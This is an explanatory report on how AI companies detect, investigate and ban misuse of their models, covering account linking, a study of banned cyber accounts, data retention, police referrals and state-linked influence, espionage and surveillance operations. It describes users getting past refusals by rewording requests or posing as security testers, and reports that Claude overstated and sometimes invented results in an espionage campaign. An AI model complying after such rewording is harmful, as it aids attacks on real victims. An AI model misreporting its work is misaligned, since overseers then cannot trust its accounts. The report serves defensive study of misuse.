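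Shared content can also link accounts, as the identical role-play prompts did. Two accounts might contain the same half-finished program, list of targets or set of instructions. Anthropic compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use and checks its own records against outside sources such as industry reports on attackers.

Most of these signals are weak alone and stronger together. In terms of odds,

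final odds = initial odds × L₁ × L₂

where each L is how many times more common a signal is among accounts with the same operator than among unrelated ones. As an illustration, suppose the initial odds that two accounts share an operator are one to a million. If a shared network address is 1,000 times more common among accounts with the same operator, it raises the odds to only one to a thousand. If the accounts also contain the same unpublished program, and that is 100,000 times more common, the odds become 100 to one in favour.

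The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent. Two colleagues at a security firm may share an office network and a program for the same innocent reason, so the second signal adds much less evidence than the formula implies. Even a certain link shows only that the accounts belong together, which is not an offence in itself. Resale creates the opposite problem, because one account contains the work of many people and its history doesn't reliably describe any one of them.

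### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company had found them through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team. The researchers chose these from all the accounts banned in that period because they knew enough about each one to map its activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

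The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods described in each summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad aims such as gaining access or stealing data. The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

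| Part | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and the risk of the interface, with coding agents and programmatic access scoring highest |
| Impact | 0–30 | Classifier scores and investigators' judgement of actual or potential consequences |

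Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice cases where one of the three is missing. One of their examples is a novice who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a program that can spread between computers by itself. If that case scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplication would give 0 and addition 50. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves rather than predicting whether an attack will succeed. Adding also means that an account can score fairly high without any clear sign of malicious intent.

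Most attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. They used about 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) to work on malware, but only 54 for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because it gives techniques of this kind the most weight.

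The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Identifying user accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more common, while phishing, which attackers use to get into a network, became 8.6% less common. Both changes in method are consistent with attackers using AI at later stages of their operations.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. The researchers found a correlation of r = 0.28 between skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was no better a guide (r = 0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic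 disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack largely by itself. A reviewer who ranked accounts by apparent expertise, or by the variety of their requests, could easily have ranked it too low.

The study's sample contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught and knew a good deal about. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million accounts banned, for all reasons, in the first half of 2026. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the most skilled are missing from the study, and the correlation between skill and risk could be quite different among attackers as a whole.

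Claude also graded users' skill from their prompts and tool use. An expert who delegates everything to an agent may type the same short instructions as a novice, so some grades are probably wrong, and random errors weaken the measured correlation. If only half of the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, the true correlation would be about 0.4 instead of the measured 0.28. That is still modest, so the practical advice to reviewers probably still applies.

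The rise in risk is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to it. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, which suggests that the later summaries were not just more detailed. But the study would show the same shift towards later stages of an attack if attackers had changed nothing and Anthropic had become better at finding intruders inside networks. A larger share of serious cases among banned accounts also doesn't establish that there were more attackers.

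### The cost to privacy

Reviewing accounts over time requires storing and reading conversations, nearly all of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic uses Clio to study users' general habits, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that contain private information. Anthropic promises that this kind of analysis never examines an individual's behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company turns both protections off for safety work because they would hide the accounts it is looking for. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts, so users' privacy depends much more on who has access than on how the software is designed.

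Even the protected version may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and their answers were almost always right. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and listed protections it was exploring. An outside audit for the 2026 research programme failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider an attacker who adds conversations to the data. Anthropic also checked every group by hand before giving the results to the outside researchers, which protects users better but is hard to do for many studies.

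### How long companies keep conversations

Reviewers can examine only the records a company has kept. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests from customers' software for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps conversations that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven years. Flagging therefore lets reviewers look much further back. It helps least with the cases that account review is meant to find, in which no single request looks bad enough to flag.

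If an operation sends one revealing request every two weeks, a 30-day log will contain two or three of them at any time, and a 180-day log about 13. Short retention also limits what investigators can do with outside tips. If a security firm publishes a report on malware four months after its makers used a model to write it, the conversations may already have been deleted.

Customers with zero data retention leave even less to review. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, so it can count how many times an account was flagged. But it can't summarise the conversations or check whether the flags were correct.

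In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The company argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A few approved reviewers can read it in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

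Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company worked out with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them for serious misuse, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

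OpenAI announced a similar system in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's interactions. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem, except that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them manually. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

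The argument for storing conversations longer is strongest for patient, well-organised attackers, who can do the most damage and have the most reason to spread out their work. Isak and Dressman also found a large gain from reviewing sessions together, which supports longer storage, although they did not test how the gain depends on the number of days stored. But every extra month of storage leaves more for thieves, courts and curious employees to find, nearly all of it about innocent people. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but doesn't say how many cases it found only because it had stored the conversations. Without that number, it is hard to judge whether 30 days is too short or too long.

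Leaving the data with the customer removes some of the objections, since logs can be kept longer without letting the AI company's employees read more. But it changes who can act on a flag. Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, because the bank wants to know about the theft. It offers much less protection against misuse by the customer itself. OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it, but its staff would have to decide whether to cut off a customer without reading any prompts, unless the customer chose to share some.

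## Investigating a lead, banning accounts and telling the police

An account that stands out in review is only a lead. Before a company bans the user, investigators try to find out what the account was for, whether it broke a rule and whether other accounts belong to the same operation. In serious cases, the company must also decide whether to tell outsiders, such as a victim, a rival company or the police.

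Some leads come from outside the company. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the company found seven through its own detections and investigations. A tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya, and researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, pointed it to one in the Central African Republic.

### Choices on the way to a ban

A company can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. In one case, a user who posed as a supplier to the US defence industry had Claude draft a specification for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic could not tie the account to a specific person or company, but banned it anyway.

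Deciding when to ban an account is harder. A ban stops the model's help at once, but it also warns the operator, and investigators can no longer watch the work. Waiting may reveal more accounts, victims and tools, but the operator can keep using the model in the meantime, and the harm from that can be serious. A cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether its investigators were already watching.

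Blocking dangerous requests makes it safer to delay a ban while investigating. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, so Anthropic could investigate further with little risk of helping the project. It found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. If it had banned just one account, it might never have found the platform. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

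Investigators also decide how many accounts to ban. If they remove only one, an organised group can carry on from another. In its weapons cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to the people responsible. A group of Russian freelancers writing software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work. Under that practice, Anthropic would ban all nine. Against large networks of fake accounts, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation that controls them instead of removing accounts one at a time. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

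Finally, a company decides how much to make public. Publishing a case can alert other companies and expose a sponsor, but it shows operators which habits gave them away. Anthropic named a French advertising company, LKM, as the source of about 70 fake news sites. It withheld the names and countries of the scientists in its five biology cases, because it does not assert that they intended harm and naming them could put them at risk. In a case of deceptive dating apps, it published some of the web domains but sent the details of how the apps had evaded store review directly to Apple and Google.

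### A radio station in Bangui

The Central African case, GTG-04001 in Anthropic's numbering, went through every step from a tip to new detectors. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group. The project had reported that in 2017 Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui.

Anthropic's investigators found an account that a Russian speaker in Bangui was using to produce daily content for the station with Claude. Most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a reviewer who read only the output might have seen nothing wrong. But the user had instructed Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories, and to remove the formatting habits that make text look AI-generated.

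The user also managed the station's staff with Claude's help. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a scoring system to help decide whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Other tasks included tracking opposition politicians and forging gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. Some of these tasks might have an innocent explanation, but hardly all of them.

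Claude's refusals had a limited effect. When it flagged the political criteria in the scoring system, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The user also wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. When Claude refused, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources.

Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the influence branch of Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps, and concluded that the user was Politology's local media coordinator. Anthropic says Russia's foreign intelligence service probably took control of Politology in late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner's reporting confirmed the identities of the people involved without relying on Anthropic's account data. But the tip came from the same project, so this confirmation is weaker support than a third source would have been. The case for a ban was stronger than the case for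 the attribution, because the forged documents and instructions broke the rules regardless of who the user worked for.

Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it. It then built automated detectors for the recurring habits that distinguished the operation from other users. It has not reported how many later accounts those detectors caught.

By then, the operation had an audience. Anthropic put it in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads, because the station broadcast the content every day and Telegram channels and local news outlets passed it on. The ban could not take the station off the air, and it probably deprived the operation of labour more than direction, because the operator seems to have done most of the planning before giving Claude anything to write. Anthropic gives no dates for the tip or the ban,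 so it is unclear how long Claude helped the station after the first warning.

### Rules that are easier to prove than intent

The Bangui account left an unusually clear record of its purpose. When the record is less clear, a company can rely on a rule whose violation is easier to prove, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude from countries it does not serve. The threat report cites this policy as a ground for the ban in at least five cases.

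| User | Work done with Claude | Stated ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Building surveillance tools and profiling Iranians | Usage policy and regional policy |
| Chinese weapons developer | Drafting an anti-torpedo specification | Usage policy and regional policy |
| Russian procurement manager | Buying goods for defence customers despite European trade controls | Usage policy and regional policy |
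| Venom researcher, country withheld | Cataloguing venom molecules and designing new ones | Regional policy |
| Toxin researcher, country withheld | Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Regional policy |

Many of the other cases describe misconduct without giving the formal ground, so five is a minimum.

The two scientists' purposes were hard to judge. The venom researcher said the aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also included paralysis-causing molecules derived from export-controlled toxins. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That looks suspicious, although a scientist might do the same to protect unpublished work. Anthropic concedes that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields. But it did establish that both accounts were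 operating from unsupported regions, and it banned them for that in May 2026.

This approach lets the company prove a breach without judging anyone's motives or accusing a working scientist of making a weapon. It also lets the company act before a project becomes dangerous.

But the regional rule does not separate harmful users from harmless ones. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Applying the rule evenly would cut off all of those researchers. If Anthropic applied it only to accounts that already looked suspicious, it would still be judging intent, but users could not appeal by showing that their work was harmless, because the appeal would depend on their location. The rule also does not stop malicious users, such as the French advertising company, in countries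 that Anthropic serves.

### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Published totals for appeals give some idea of how often a company bans the wrong people. Anthropic's cover three half-years.

| Source and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
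| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Over the 18 months, the number of appeals was about 3.8% of the number of bans, and about 3.4% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic therefore reversed roughly one in 770 bans.

Anthropic reversed 4,200 of its 3.24 million bans, which is a reasonable minimum for the number that were wrong. The true number is probably higher, since some people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 110,000 bans were wrong in total. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than someone with thousands of fake accounts. But Anthropic reviews its own decisions, and a reviewer who can't tell what a user intended may uphold a wrongful ban, so the figures don't give a useful upper limit.

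The ban totals also count accounts, not people. In one case, Anthropic traced 5,380 fraudulent accounts to a single network that relayed requests for Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Bulk accounts like these could easily make up most of the totals, and readers could then learn very little from them about the few users whom investigators ban after weighing evidence of intent. A security professional mistaken for an intruder may face a far higher risk of a wrongful ban than one in 770.

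OpenAI publishes less on this question. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for user data and reports about child safety, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police. The company does publish enforcement and complaint data for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these data count warnings as suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. A ratio of complaints to suspensions would therefore measure something quite different from Anthropic's ratio of appeals to bans.

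### Telling victims, rivals and the courts

A ban limits what an operation can do next but can't recover what it has already stolen. Warning victims is most urgent when stolen passwords or keys still work. Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, and worked with victims and government authorities to contain the damage. The attackers had used one victim's stolen key to Claude for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another breach, they went through a software provider to take data from about 200 of its customers, some of whom may not have known they were affected.

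Fraud victims may be harder to reach. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the deceptive dating apps, which told users that everyone on them was human. The personas had talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic informed other AI companies as well as Apple and Google, but does not report warning the users, whom it may have had no way to contact.

Companies have good reason to tell a rival about a user who is probably using the rival's models too. The dating apps ran on several companies' models, one for conversation and others for images and suggested replies, so Anthropic could shut down only part of the operation by itself. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then found an account producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion.

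Companies usually share a list of indicators, such as web domains, network addresses and account names, that other companies can search for in their own records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for that type of activity and gave technical indicators to partners. It also found North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. Public reporting led it to many of their accounts, and private exchanges of intelligence then led to more.

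Sharing intelligence can also spread mistakes. If the first company is wrong about a user, others may ban the same person, who may never learn why several services closed their accounts at once. The published cases are ones in which sharing worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often it harms innocent users.

A lawsuit can achieve some things that a ban can't. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a suit in a US federal court in Virginia against members of a network it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that they had used customers' stolen credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed its safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful material including sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Cancelling the stolen credentials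 would have stopped that access but left the website running and the members anonymous. But a suit takes time, puts some of the company's evidence on public record, and may produce a judgment that is hard to enforce against people abroad.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies can ban a user for what they have already done, but deciding whether to tell the police often requires predicting what they will do. The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 became the test case for how companies make that prediction.

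In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had written extensively about gun violence scenarios. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account. It later confirmed that staff had considered referring the case to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

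Eight months later, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral, but had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public.

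Some other details come from people suing OpenAI. One lawsuit states that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The phrase may just be the name of a category in OpenAI's software, and an automated label does not show what the messages contained. If the user did describe a plan, the decision not to refer her would be much harder to defend. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the plaintiffs' law firm.

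Only some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT are public. An American journalist revealed some in September 2026 and reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Without the full record, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available in June 2025.

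The threshold had a weakness whatever the messages contained. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so a user planning one could pose a real danger without meeting the threshold. The company would ban that user and do nothing more. The ban would also prevent the company from seeing any further activity on the account, which matters a great deal if nobody else has been told about the user.

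### How OpenAI changed its threshold

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The criteria now cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing in a conversation. OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police under these criteria. The letter is dated 16 days after the shooting, so work on the criteria seems to have started before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI did not go back and apply them to this account.

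The wording of the test has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the evidence that can satisfy the test has changed. Trained reviewers look at a flagged conversation alongside the user's other activity and escalate a few cases to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada a direct point of contact for its police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

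A lower threshold for referring users to the police can also do harm. OpenAI argued that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a story. For example, if one in every 1,000 users whom reviewers examined for violent messages went on to attack someone, referring them all would send the police to 999 people who would not. Users who expected a visit might also stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

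Despite those numbers, a company doesn't have to be confident that a user will attack before it tells the police, only that the risk justifies a check. The police can check things that an AI company can't see, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, and in many cases they could do so without a visit. How low the threshold for a referral should be depends on how carefully the police respond, which the company can't control.

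Courts may decide how much caution the law requires. The New York Times (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, arguing that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued later that month over the same failure. A ruling against OpenAI would give every AI company a strong reason to refer more users to the police, including many who pose no danger.

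The effect of the new criteria is hard to measure. OpenAI reports that governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but it does not say how many users it reported to the police on its own initiative or how many of those reports uncovered a real threat.

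## Taking down state-linked operations

A state-linked operation is activity that investigators judge to serve a government, whether officials, contractors or sympathisers carry it out. An AI company can call the police if it fears a user will attack someone, but this is little help when the user works for a foreign police force or spy agency. State-linked operators usually live where nobody will arrest them, so AI companies have to rely mostly on bans, warnings to victims and publicity. OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), though some served private clients. How much a takedown achieves depends largely on what the operators were using the model for.

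### Espionage

The best-known espionage case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

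Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Some security researchers doubted the estimate. Anthropic had published no network addresses, malware samples or other indicators that would let defenders look for the group in their own records, so outsiders had little to check. The figure also depends on how work is counted, since an agent that runs thousands of commands does most of the work by volume even if a person chose the victim. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so people had to check its findings.

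In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Russian group, GTG-20006, that had automated much of its routine work. Its AI workflows covered tasks from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and one rebuilt the group's malware after it was detected. Human operators chose each target and otherwise mostly adjusted the workflows' instructions. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. Most were ministries, defence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, a complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

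Banning the accounts deprived the group of that labour, at least until it could move its workflows to another model. The bans could not recover the stolen email or remove malware from victims' devices, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the group has resumed. The company did publish indicators this time, but they may go out of date quickly when attackers can rebuild their tools automatically.

Part of the account has outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own report on a method the group had used to steal data and infect devices through hotel networks. The report confirms that somebody was attacking hotel guests this way, but it doesn't show what Claude contributed, which Anthropic was in the best position to see.

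Google's threat intelligence group found in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that government-backed hackers were using Gemini for research, translation and debugging, and that they were working faster but had not developed new capabilities. By November 2025, Google was describing malware that sent requests to a language model while running, including a program that the Russian group APT28 had used against Ukraine. That program relied on an open-weight Chinese model hosted by another company, so banning Gemini accounts could not have stopped it.

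### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two influence operations, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

"Dark Clark" targeted Latin America and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used an invented leader named Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on India's ties with the region. They hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many containing original research. The researchers don't seem to have known they were working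 for Russians.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

Some of the fakes drew attention from officials and the press. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Peru, the operators claimed to have emailed schools, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Matching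 stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published in 2020.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets written in batches of 50 |
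| Two | Several platforms without reaching outsiders, or outsiders on only one platform | The French advertising company's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Russian campaign to promote a supposed expert community in Israel |
| Four | Mainstream media | The Wagner-founded radio station in Bangui |
| Five | Amplification by prominent people | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these operations |

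"Dark Clark" was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), the fact-checks and official denials help explain the rating, since authorities tend to deny a story only once it is too big to ignore. The Polish politician's reaction also fits Nimmo's definition of Category Five.

The rating doesn't measure how many people believed the stories or how much AI contributed to them. The Peruvian episode seems to have begun with a fake email, which a competent propagandist could have written quickly without ChatGPT. Some of the evidence comes from the operators themselves, who had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned that it could not take their claims "at face value". The press stories and the Bolivian denial are public,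 but the claim that schools followed the instructions comes from the operators' reports to their superior.

The operators of "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft emails offering them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, and rated the articles Category Four. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew so little response that OpenAI rated them Category Two.

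The first known article appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. OpenAI did not name the outlets. Bot Mutiny reports that NPR, the American public radio network, identified two of them as Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication. The operators can invent new false names, but once editors know the current ones, they can remove the articles and refuse new ones, which may damage the operation more than losing ChatGPT.

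### A Chinese operator's status reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a banned ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan called for fake accounts and for people posing as foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians. ChatGPT refused to help.

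At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found a small number of uses on several platforms from late October. The hashtag appeared beside memes about Takaichi that did not seem to come from OpenAI's models.

The user had also been editing reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people were doing this work in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The tactics included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, spreading a fake obituary of a living activist, and posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic in America.

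Most of the online posts seem to have reached almost nobody. By the user's own count, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The Takaichi videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each. But view counts are a poor measure of the harm to people the operators threaten directly or whose families they harass. Some of the reports described dissidents who had posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not prove these claims but thought people should take them seriously.

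The ban can't have slowed the organisation much. It took away a tool for editing and planning, but the organisation had hundreds of staff and was already trying out Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. The case was probably more useful as intelligence, because it gave platforms and dissidents a description of the tactics. The case also shows the limits of a refusal, which kept ChatGPT out of the planning but did not protect Takaichi.

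Other influence operations have also continued after being banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, and used other companies' AI tools to make videos. After OpenAI took down accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, the institute's website stayed up and continued to publish, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

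### Surveillance and repression

Security services have used models to watch dissidents as well as to attack them online. GTG-14021 is Anthropic's name for three related cases of "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent:

- A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to monitor public opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.
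- A user at a police academy had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covered stopping people from filing petitions, coercive summonses and close monitoring.
- A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote up its method as a manual for the rest of the bureau.

The bureau also asked where its targets would gather. It wanted the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and the venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Someone planning to join the march might ask the same question. Anthropic considered the bureau's requests the most serious part of the case because the details could help it prepare an operation at the events.

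Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases. Claude refused one attempt to produce a weekly stability maintenance report, but the user prompted it again and got the guidance on the ten citizens. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened, perhaps because a summary of news about activists looks like something a journalist or human rights group would ask for. The two failures probably need different remedies. Training against reworded requests might help with the first, since Claude did initially refuse.

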